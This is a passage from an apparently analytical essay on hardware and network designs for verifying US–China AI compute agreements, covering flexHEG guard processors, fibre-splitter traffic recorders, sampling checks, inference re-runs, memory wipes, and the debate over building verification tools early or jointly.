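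Scientists can also maintain trust through less official contact. Yan Jie, who was lead author on the review with Glaser, worked at both Princeton and the China Academy of Engineering Physics. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on American physical encryption research and presents its own zero-knowledge method. Chinese specialists therefore know this work well and could help design a joint device if both governments allowed it.

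Most of these devices never entered a treaty, but this does not prove they would have failed. The treaties counted missiles and bombers, so inspectors did not need to identify a warhead before its destruction. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. Governments therefore never had to decide whether an imperfect device was good enough.

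## AI verification designs for states that distrust each other's chips

Designers of AI verification systems face the same problem as builders of information barriers: nobody can show that a complex chip contains nothing hidden. Some designers want rivals to agree on one small guard processor, open enough for both to trust. Others would let each side use only its own processors, connected so that neither side has to trust the other's. The choice affects how soon an agreement could start, how closely inspectors would have to guard a data centre, and whether a foreign government could switch off the chips inside.

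### One guard processor for both sides

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a plan for a processor that would act as a neutral inspector. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* because they doubt that the major powers could find a person or organisation they all trusted with the job.

An AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor". All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also read some of the chip's internal state. The processor would record the chip's work and sign statements about it. The processors for thousands of chips could combine their records and confirm, for example, that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount.

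If someone broke into the enclosure, a circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also make the AI chip useless by burning out tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Both states would have to trust the same processor. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the whole design and letting experts from each side question every decision in it. The parties would investigate any choice that the designers could not justify, a check that might have caught the unexplained constants in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They would also supervise the factories and take sample devices apart to compare them with the design.

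Petrie and colleagues sketch a path in which all this scrutiny comes late. Companies would first adapt confidential computing and network cards they already sell, and the United States might then require the result in data centres abroad as a condition of chip exports. International review would follow once governments wanted an agreement. They accept that the early system would not be entirely trustworthy, because no international body would have watched its production. China would also first encounter the system as an American export condition, much like the location checks it has already objected to.

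FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. The guarantee processor might block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months, and several key states or a large majority would have to sign each update. China would probably insist on a veto, since the United States and its allies might otherwise outvote it. But with this design, any power with a veto could halt all the chips covered by the agreement by refusing to sign an update.

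A version that only reported would avoid this problem, and Petrie and colleagues argue that it would give states no coercive power they lack today. A rival would find that version easier to accept. For the stricter version, the options Petrie and colleagues describe include a list of workloads that nobody could ever block.

### The case against a shared chip

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the field should put very little effort into processors that two rival states would both trust. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya points to hardware Trojans that researchers made by changing the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors. These Trojans added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal them.

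A simple guard processor also needs complicated parts around it. For instance, a device that reads an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light signals into digital data. According to Cankaya's draft, security agencies need years and expensive facilities to secure such processors, even for their own country's use.

The other main reason is time. AI chips take years to bring to market, and Cankaya wants equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. Petrie and colleagues agree that a highly secure flexHEG could take several years, so they want governments to start early.

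They reply to the sceptics that a device can be useful before rivals fully trust it. A partly trusted guard processor would make states somewhat more confident in what they learn by other means, and a few prototypes would be enough for two governments to test an AI model together. A finished flexHEG would also protect itself wherever it was located. Systems that rely on separate processors need guards around every building, which would be hard to provide for chips scattered across thousands of small sites.

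That advantage would take time to arrive. The early versions that Petrie and colleagues describe rely on locks, seals and cameras, much as Cankaya's system does. For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya therefore has the stronger case, because both approaches would need guarded buildings but only flexHEG would also need a chip that both sides trusted. The long record of failed attempts in nuclear arms control supports this view. Better tools could improve flexHEG's prospects later. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a talk on how cheaper mathematical proofs of correctness could help eliminate flaws in hardware and software. Such proofs would cover only the design, so inspectors would still have to find out whether the factory had followed it.

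### A traffic recorder that each side can check

Cankaya and four co-authors have designed a recorder for data-centre traffic that does not need a shared processor. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world, making it very hard for the host to get the results of a forbidden computation out without leaving a record. The device would not stop the computation itself, but results that never leave the building are of limited use.

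The device would handle traffic as follows:

1. Customers' requests arrive in encrypted form. A gateway decrypts them and sends them on to the device in small units called packets. The AI's answers take the same route in reverse.
2. The device overwrites any part of a packet's header, or address label, that the sender could have chosen freely. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. A processor that the inspector trusts computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets.
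4. The hashes travel towards the inspector along a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on this fibre sends part of the light to the host, which thus receives an exact copy.
5. The host recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy. If they match, the inspector's processor has sent the agreed hashes and no other data.
6. The host's own equipment re-sends the hashes at set times, so the inspector's processor cannot signal through small delays or changes in the light. Another splitter shows the inspector's processor what the host passed on, so that it can detect any alteration.
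7. Both sides store the hashes and note when they received them. The inspector later chooses some at random, and the host must supply the original data for checking in a secure facility.

Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a hash could not reveal a message hidden in the timing of packets. The device therefore has to clean the traffic of such messages as well as record it. Cleaning requires random numbers, and if either side chose them alone, it could hide a message in them. So the host and the inspector each pick a number and lock it in before seeing the other's. The device combines the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the host picked 1011 and the inspector 0110, the device would produce 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as one of them chose at random, and both can confirm through splitters that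 the device used it.

Each side thus relies on its own processors and checks what the other side's processors send. The parts that both sides must trust are optical. In a common type of splitter, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that light from one spreads into both. Cankaya's draft suggests that inspectors could examine this joint under a microscope, and that spare parts should be ready so that either side could send one to a laboratory at short notice. Any given data has only one correct hash, so the sender cannot use the hash to carry the kind of hidden message that Simmons found in digital signatures.

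A Chinese host would still have to let an American processor read all its decrypted traffic. If the processor had a hidden radio, the splitter would not detect it. The host would have to shield and watch the device, but that is easier than proving the processor harmless. The host knows exactly what should come out of the fibre and can treat anything else as a violation.

Most of the components already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that companies sell fibre splitters in large numbers, and that the German stock exchange uses fast programmable taps to record trading traffic. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their design in software, at about 39 megabits per second, but say it still needs testing in practice.

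### How many records the inspector must check

The formula for random checks of a chip registry, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, applies to traffic records too. Cankaya and colleagues use the example of 0.1 percent false records and 3,200 checks:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 = 1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 1 − 0.041 ≈ 0.96

The inspector has about a 96 percent chance of catching the host. With 300 checks the chance would be 26 percent, and with 10,000 it would exceed 99.99 percent. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs no more checks than one with 1,000.

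*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that 200,000 AI chips would answer about 17 billion requests a day, so a host that misreported just 0.1 percent of them would still misreport about 17 million. If the host misreported only 0.01 percent, 3,200 checks a day would have a 27 percent chance of catching it on any given day. Persistent cheating would be riskier, because the chance of detection would rise to 96 percent over ten days.

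Sampling works as a deterrent because a state that cheats in secret has to stay hidden every time. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

The consequences of cheating depend on what happens after an alarm, and false alarms can weaken them. If the checking software flagged one honest record in 1,000, then 3,200 checks of honest records would have a 96 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Inspectors might get used to dismissing alarms as faults. Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft thought this was its least developed part, especially where AI programs would judge whether someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual faults before the system goes into service and agreeing on a procedure for investigating the rest, but the draft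 does not specify that procedure.

### Running the sampled work again

A matching hash shows that the host has supplied the original data. The inspector must still check whether the declared AI model gave the answers in that data, and the direct way is to rerun the model on the same requests. This requires putting the host's models and its customers' data into a computer that the inspector trusts, without letting the inspector see them.

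Cankaya's draft describes a design with three small groups of computers. The host would trust one, the inspector another and a third party the last, and each group would have hardware and software from different sources. Splitters would give all three the same data. The computers would compare their verdicts before anything left the room, and both governments would see any output. If there was no problem, the output might be only the hashes that the inspector had asked about. If the verdicts differed, nothing would come out and the two sides would investigate.

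The third party would have less power than a neutral supplier such as Crypto AG had. It could delay a result, but its computers could not release anything unless the other two agreed.

Large models need powerful AI chips, which neither side could fully inspect. Cankaya therefore proposes that a small trusted processor pass the inputs to a fast, untrusted chip but hold back the host's claimed answer, so that a compromised chip could not copy it. The fast chip would do the calculation, and the trusted processor would compare the result with the host's answer.

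In this arrangement, a Chinese inspector could use NVIDIA chips for the heavy computation without trusting NVIDIA. Cankaya counts a processor as trusted only if the party that relies on it has made and assembled it in its own country. China could meet that condition much more easily with a small, simple processor than with a leading AI chip.

The two governments would have to agree on where to put the computers. If each data centre had its own set, the host's data would never have to leave the building, but every extra set would be another place where secrets could leak to the inspector. A few shared centres would be easier to guard, but the host would have to send them its data. Cankaya estimates that a set could fit in as few as three server racks, small enough to guard very closely. It would need close guarding because the inspector's machines would handle the host's secrets directly,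 and even a few leaked bits could matter.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running an AI model does not always produce the same answer, because computers round the results of additions, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip does a huge number of these additions, and a small difference can eventually change a word in the answer.

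If inspectors tolerated these differences, a host could use them to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits for each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte AI model could leave the building in less than three days. The estimate assumes that every chip is working at full capacity and that the host controls all the answers. Even so, this leak is far larger than any other they expect to remain in their design. The design leaves exact replay to other researchers.

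The remedy is to make the calculation repeatable. The host would record the type of chip, the model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya reports using such information in a software emulator to reproduce exactly the calculations of Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model. Leading models are far larger, and the emulator was not built for speed, though it would only have to re-run a sample of the calculations.

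One reader objected that exact replay would force companies to freeze their software and slow honest work. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests beginning with inference and relying on audits of finished models until researchers can verify training. The inability to verify training is a serious gap for a treaty whose main purpose is to limit it.

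Zero-knowledge proofs, the mathematical methods that inspired some warhead tests, could one day replace the re-run. The host would prove that a certain model had produced a certain answer, and the inspector's computers would never handle the model. The proofs are slow to produce. One for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a single chip. But the host would need to prove only a sample of the work. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and that if none failed, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the work broke the rules. Reproducing the original rounding inside a proof is still an unsolved problem.

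### Guarding the building

The traffic recorder is of little use if data can leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the data centre and has confirmed that every connection passes through the recorder, but they do not design this protection. They also do not address data centres that the host has never declared.

In Cankaya's draft, guards or cameras would record everyone who entered and what equipment they touched. The inspector would install sensors for unexpected radio signals and sound that would send out nothing but an alarm. Specialists would examine random samples of the optical parts. The draft also proposes filters for the power lines and deliberate radio noise, which would drown out weak signals and might cost less than sealing the whole building.

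These arrangements replace trust in a chip with trust in people and routines. States have more experience relying on these, for example from years of monitoring missile factories at Votkinsk and Magna. But a large data centre is harder to monitor than a missile factory with a few gates, because it has many thousands of cables and technicians constantly replacing parts. The guards might also spy on the host, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

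Secret data centres would need a separate solution. A reader of the draft pointed out that checking declared sites would not help if a government could fill a secret one with chips. Cankaya agreed and described the remedy as more political than technical. Finding secret sites would require the chip registries and satellite searches discussed earlier.

### Switching chips off and wiping their memory

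An agreement that called for a complete halt would need much less technology, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off, not what they had been computing. Workers could disconnect the power to a data hall in front of inspectors, who would seal the connection and come back to check it. An ordinary electricity meter or thermal camera could give warning of a restart between visits. Neither side would have to trust any chip, but both would have to trust the seals and agree on how many chips the hall contained.

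This makes switching chips off the easiest measure for rivals to verify, but also one of the most expensive, because idle chips earn nothing. So it would suit an emergency pause or a reserve of surplus chips better than a rule that lets AI services continue. The host would keep its chips and could break the seals at any time, which inspectors would notice but could not prevent.

Some rules might allow the chips to run but require the host to clear their memory first, so that no unfinished training run or undeclared model remains. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that is building verification equipment, describes a way to check this without trusting the host's chips. The inspector sends a starting number, and the host's machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill all its memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows only a moment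 for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing numbers and would run out of time.

Amodo allows one millisecond for a reply. Its test processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, so the firm arranged the numbers to make replacing a missing one take at least 65,536 hashes.

On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, the method wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Amodo then ran it on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. The results imply that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, excluding disks. Disks take much longer to wipe. A one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than a day. Amodo corrected its first published figures because they had left out part of a security requirement.

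The inspector would need to know how much memory the machine really had. US inspectors could ask the manufacturer of an American chip, but for a Huawei chip they would have to rely on Chinese figures or examine samples themselves.

### Six layers of evidence

States would not have to rely on any one of these methods. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work and think a full version of each could verify compliance by itself.

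| Layer | What the inspector learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Reports from the chips | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
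| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and computer intrusions | Hostile, and hard for others to confirm |

FlexHEG belongs with the network taps in this scheme, because it too intercepts the data that a chip exchanges with the outside.

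Suppose that three layers each had a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, and that their failures had nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − 0.6)^3 = 1 − 0.064 ≈ 94 percent

Cross-checking matters for equipment that one side has built alone. A Chinese inspector might have little trust in attestation reports from American chips, but could compare them with power readings from a Chinese meter and with what the staff said. A false report would then go undetected only if it matched evidence that the chip's maker did not control.

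The layers would overlap in practice, so the real figure is lower. Taps and sensors might both send their data to the same trusted computers, and a flaw there would weaken both. Whistleblowers and interviews do not share that weakness and need little new technology, so Baker and colleagues think they could be ready soonest. Their effectiveness in a country that punishes informants is much less certain. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

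Each extra layer also gives the inspector another chance to catch a violation, but it exposes the host to another foreign device or visitor that might leak a secret. If each of five devices had a 1 percent chance of leaking something important, the host's total risk would be nearly 5 percent. The host might prefer one device it understood well, even if several crude ones would serve the inspector better. Simple sensors are easier to accept because they reveal little, and *AViD Workshop 2026* counts this coarseness as a possible advantage between states.

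### Prototypes and paper designs in 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo was already building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Its software, DiFR, tests whether the declared model could have produced an answer, allowing for small rounding differences, so the pilot does not depend on exact replay. Amodo gives no results for the combined system. The memory wipes are a separate project that has produced measurements.

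Lucid Computing, a startup, has concentrated on testing whether a verification system survives attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid is adding equipment to two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, to check where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they have loaded. The system compares NVIDIA's attestation reports with power readings, network measurements and a signed description of each job.

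The institute runs the attacks and sets the test plan without showing it to Lucid first. The two agreed in advance to publish the results, including failures. The system's targets are to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent, and to detect network traffic above an approved level and unauthorised movement of the chips. The announcement contains no results.

Lucid Computing says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". A large data centre might have 100,000 chips, over 6,000 times as many as the test, and the company does not yet know how to install its equipment on that scale. It also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that research on checking methods was advancing well but that work on securing the re-run computers and installing taps properly was not on track. Nobody had begun organised attacks on re-running systems. Lucid has also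 offered researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish their findings, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee them AI chips.

| Design | What both sides must trust | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and its keys | A proposal, though companies sell related security products |
| Traffic recorder with fibre splitters | Optical parts and the guarding of the building | On paper, with a partial software simulation |
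| Re-running on separately trusted computers | Optical parts, strict isolation and guards | The three-party version is on paper; Amodo is building a simpler pilot |
| Memory wipes | The stated size of the memory | Tests on single machines |
| Switching chips off | Seals and the number of chips | Could use ordinary equipment |

There is no public sign that a Chinese team has built or tested one of these verification systems, though Chinese companies or weapons laboratories may be doing such work without publishing it. Amodo and Lucid do not mention a Chinese partner. More than 100 people attended the May workshop, including researchers from American and European institutions, and *AViD Workshop 2026* names no Chinese team among those presenting prototypes.

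The Chinese company DeepSeek, a leading AI developer, released software in April 2026 that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues cite it as evidence that exact replay can work outside the laboratory. DeepSeek probably wanted to make training more stable, but the software also suits verification because inspectors from any country can read it.

The designs without a shared chip still require each side to supply processors it made itself. A team from one country can build both halves and show that the signals match, but it cannot show that Chinese or American engineers would accept the other country's half after examining it.

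## Whether to build first or design together

The verification prototypes made public so far come mostly from Western teams. Those teams could keep building alone or wait until Chinese engineers join them. Hardware takes years to develop, so governments that wait for a treaty before starting may have no way to verify compliance when they sign one. But a rival has the most influence over a device's design before it is built.

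### The case for building early

O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers cannot wait for governments to ask for chip functions, because changes to AI hardware or its software take so long to reach commercial production. They want to prepare a set of tools that governments and AI developers could later choose to use. Since nobody can predict which risks will need rules, they prefer tools that could serve several purposes.

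They also think verification can reduce mutual suspicion. A developer that suspects its competitors of secretly breaking a rule may break it too for fear of falling behind, and all of them may end up racing even if each would have preferred restraint. A tool that lets each side prove its compliance removes some of that fear and lets governments consider agreements they would otherwise dismiss as impossible to check.

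Ammann and Dalrymple apply this argument in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which proposes a three-year, publicly backed programme costing about $30 million. It would build a guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, much like flexHEG, which they helped devise. The money could go to several competing teams, as in programmes run by the US defence research agency DARPA, or to a single temporary organisation with one technical goal. Either way, the programme would stop at a mature prototype, and chip companies would then make their own versions from open specifications.

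Ammann and Dalrymple don't expect the industry to do this unprompted, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They also think data centres built over the next few years will hold most future AI hardware, so a device that arrived late would miss them.

AI developers have been compared to people who sold used cars before the odometer existed. Sellers knew how far a car had travelled but could not prove it, so buyers were wary. The comparison works well for companies and their customers, but less well for rival states. The carmaker that installs an odometer usually has no stake in a later sale between two strangers, whereas an American chip company answers to the government of one of the parties.

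Another difficulty is that the people who want to build early have several uses in mind. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip functions could help vendors catch customers who break their terms of service, such as those who join gaming chips together to train AI. They also discuss operating licences for "less trusted actors" and want access to large-scale computing to depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations". Ammann and Dalrymple would let exporters set detailed conditions on how foreign buyers use their chips. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the same circuit would serve both a treaty and a policy aimed at China. Engineers who build before any treaty exists have to design for current customers and laws, including American export controls.

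### What the July 2026 appeal asked for

"Pacing the Frontier", an appeal that employees of leading AI developers published in July 2026, is less clearly an argument for building alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text with 1,224 signatures. The appeal warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that neither companies nor countries want to slow down by themselves. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

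The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also did not mention verification, name a device or say who should build one. They addressed their request to Washington but called for an international effort, so people who want to build first and people who want to design together could both sign the text.

Some signatories added more specific comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", even if the world never needs to use it. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) likewise relies on a coalition led by those two countries, and makes verification central because the two countries do not trust each other.

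OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the appeal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. According to a count quoted by thezvi, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many of the signatories were senior. But thezvi's list of leading signatories includes nobody from a Chinese developer, so the appeal is evidence of what people in the Western industry want, not of what a rival would accept.

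The programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose may also take too long, given the timing in the appeal. Wolfe wrote that many experts consider an explosive acceleration of AI plausible within two years. A three-year programme that began in early 2027 would deliver its prototype around the start of 2030, and companies would still have to put it into production. If AI does accelerate that soon, devices assembled from parts already on sale would be the most useful equipment in the short term. People who expect slower progress have more reason to invest in new chips.

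IFP, the Washington think tank that published Ammann and Dalrymple's essay, answered the appeal with 23 recommendations. One is for the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Another is for countries with national AI institutes to work together to build their technical capacity for verification.

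Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises the same package, which would speed up verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" and extend the American lead over China. The two aims are compatible from Washington's point of view, because a country that is ahead can spend time on safety with less risk of falling behind. But the combination could lead Beijing to see an offer of verification as a way to preserve the American lead.

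### The case for joint research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue for working together from the start. They argue that an agreement will probably be trusted only if the parties can check every layer of the technology and procedures it relies on. Rivals that cooperate on the lowest layers, such as hardware, are more likely to trust what others build on top. Joint work could also make the tools fit both countries' existing equipment with few changes.

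The paper compares four fields in which rivals might cooperate: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure such as computing resources, and tests of AI models. For each, it considers whether joint work would make AI more powerful in general, expose secrets, help the rival catch up, or give it a chance to do harm. It concludes that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on the other two.

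Verification is relatively low-risk, mainly because it confirms claims that someone has already made. If a developer declares how much computing power it used to train a model, a method for checking that figure does not teach anyone to build a better model. Tests of dangerous capabilities are riskier because they can reveal things that neither side knew. Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for some mathematical methods of verifying software, which might also uncover unknown properties of a system.

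American and Chinese researchers already know how to work together. They write more joint papers than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. But most American AI safety work has no foreign co-author, and writing a paper together is much easier than agreeing on what goes inside a sealed device.

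None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation. Their argument about what would make both sides trust a tool is plausible, and the nuclear projects partly support it, but it is mainly a Western account of what China would need.

### Leaked secrets and planted weaknesses

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint design could expose sensitive information. To design a function for an AI chip, engineers may need detailed knowledge of the chip, which the maker and its government would not want to share with a rival. Visits to data centres to test equipment could reveal which security systems the operator uses. The accusations that ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories suggest that even a suspected leak could badly damage a joint project.

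One remedy is to work on devices that do not depend on the details of the AI chip. A team could develop a power meter or a traffic recorder without learning how NVIDIA or Huawei arranges its circuits. Simple equipment is also easier to inspect, which is another reason to begin outside the chip.

US export rules may also restrict American researchers. Bucknall and colleagues note that these rules cover some encryption software, and that universities may expect their staff to check the rules before working with foreign partners. A verification device relies on encryption, signatures or hashes for much of its security, so a joint team might need official permission to exchange working code.

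A partner could also plant what the paper calls a "verification backdoor", a hidden weakness that would let it appear to comply while breaking the rules. This would harm the inspector, whereas the backdoors that the Chinese regulator alleged in the H20 would harm the host by spying on it. For example, a partner might make a traffic recorder skip packets that carry a certain pattern. The partner would not need to steal anything during the project, and might not use the weakness until years after the agreement took effect.

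Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the whole system in the open and offering large rewards to outsiders who find flaws. Open development would help against clumsy sabotage but is less certain to work against a state, which might value a secret way to cheat far more than any reward and could pay its own experts to keep quiet. The faulty random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG entered an international standard even though its method was public.

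The possibility of planted weaknesses does not favour building alone, though, because a sole builder has even more freedom to insert one. In a joint project, each side can at least watch the other's engineers. Joint work adds the risk that the parties will relax their checks because they helped to make the device, so each side would still need specialists who had taken no part in the project to attack it.

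### What an early start would fix in place

A more limited plan falls between these positions. One side builds components, drafts open standards and publishes test results, but leaves the final design, the manufacturing and the keys to negotiation. Both camps' proposals include parts of this plan. O'Gara and colleagues want tools that governments can ignore, Ammann and Dalrymple want open specifications that different companies can follow, and Bucknall and colleagues count parallel work towards a shared goal as a form of cooperation.

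According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States did something similar in the early 1960s when it shared basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, because both countries would benefit from preventing an accidental detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A state that receives only a design can build the lock itself and choose its own codes, so it has much less to fear than Pakistan did when it considered finished American hardware.

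International encryption standards are a more recent example. Countries have worked together on them through bodies such as ISO while keeping their own secure products. Similarly, American engineers could publish a format for the hashes that a traffic recorder sends, and Chinese engineers could make a processor that produces them.

Whether an early start does harm depends on how easily the parties could later undo each piece of work.

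| What one side makes first | What the parties could still change | What they would find hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and attack tests | Nearly everything, since a rival can repeat them | Published details that help an attacker |
| Draft standards | The wording, until companies adopt it | Products that already follow it |
| Devices outside the chip | The device, at the cost of a replacement | Cabling and building layouts made to fit it |
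| Firmware | The code | Control of updates, if the chip accepts only one party's signature |
| Keys | Added keys, if the designer left room for them | Factory keys and any secret copies |
| Circuits inside AI chips | The next generation of chips | Every chip already sold |

There is a strong case for building first when the work involves experiments or external devices. If China rejected an American network tap, the two sides could replace it without replacing the AI chips, and the work would still have shown which attacks succeed. Building a function into the chip first is riskier, because data centres might hold millions of chips with American keys by the time negotiators met, and China could only ask for something different in later models.

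Ammann and Dalrymple want firmware that the operators can update securely after installation, partly so that the rules can change with policy. That flexibility would be valuable in a negotiation if the right to sign updates could also be transferred. If the vendor kept that right, one side would have continuing power over the other's data centres.

Waiting also has drawbacks. If nobody develops verification devices, companies will fill their data centres with chips whose attestation functions were designed for paying customers, and negotiators will have to work with those. A government may also be more willing to discuss verification after it has seen a working device, even one it would never install. The limited plan addresses both points reasonably well, but it relies on companies and governments showing restraint. A company that has spent years on a device will want to sell it, and a government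 that has paid for a working system may see little reason to reopen the design.

Early builders could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what to leave unfinished. They might install only test keys, record the reason for each design choice, and keep the equipment out of export law until after talks. The last looks hardest, because the Chip Security Act is already close to becoming law.

### Neutral bodies and third countries

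A third party could do the work, which would avoid a choice between American and Chinese builders, but there are few neutral candidates for advanced chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most of the companies that dominate the supply chain are in countries allied with the United States, and they count this as an advantage for governing AI. China would probably see a Dutch, Japanese or South Korean chip as only slightly more independent than an American one.

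Many countries could make simpler devices, such as power meters or recorders assembled from standard parts. But making them in a neutral country would not be enough to earn rivals' trust. Crypto AG was a Swiss company, and its customers later discovered that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned it and rigged its encryption machines.

Software offers a more encouraging precedent. Britain's AI Safety Institute built Inspect, a set of tools for testing AI models, and a Singaporean foundation built a similar one called Moonshot. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used both in a joint trial, although neither was built through international cooperation. Governments in the network were evidently willing to use tools they had not helped build. However, China was not among the network's founding members. The tools also differ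 from a sealed device because anyone can read the software and run it on their own computers.

International organisations could also write the standards, but rivals compete for influence inside them. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese interests pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, and then used trade rules to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. They regard this as an exception and think the most influential bodies still work well. The NSA's conduct at ISO gives China a similar reason to be wary of standards that Americans propose.

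A third party may be more useful as a referee than as the only builder. It could store reference samples, choose which devices to dismantle, organise attacks on prototypes and record the results. The test ban organisation does something similar for its monitoring stations. Following IFP's recommendation on national AI institutes could provide some of the specialists, though many would come from American allies. China might insist that the third party also include institutes from countries closer to it, and the two groups could then check each other's work.

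### Chinese support for verification

Chinese scientists have supported verification research in principle. Bucknall and colleagues cite a meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial forum for Western and Chinese academics. The meeting identified methods for checking claims about AI systems as a possible area for cooperation. A scientist could support such research and still object to a particular device, such as an NVIDIA attestation key or an American location check.

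Other Chinese statements are even more general. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI "promising" and credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. Such optimism is compatible with almost any position on verification equipment.

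Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and other commentators in China thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American controls whatever the talks produced. A verification proposal from the US government would probably meet the same suspicion at first.

These statements are a small and uneven sample, and many were made in English or relayed by foreign reporters. Chinese specialists conduct most of their debate in Chinese, and people who work on military or cryptographic equipment may not publish their views at all, so the sample can't show that they have no interest in verification. The available statements support research and dialogue, while the Chinese government's clearest position on a specific mechanism is still its regulator's complaint about tracking and shutdown functions in American chips.

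The United States and China distrust each other's technology. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reported in early November that the US government had just ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. An American inspectorate could now find it politically difficult to use even the software DeepSeek has published for exactly repeatable calculations.

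### The AI dialogue and the talks in Shenzhen

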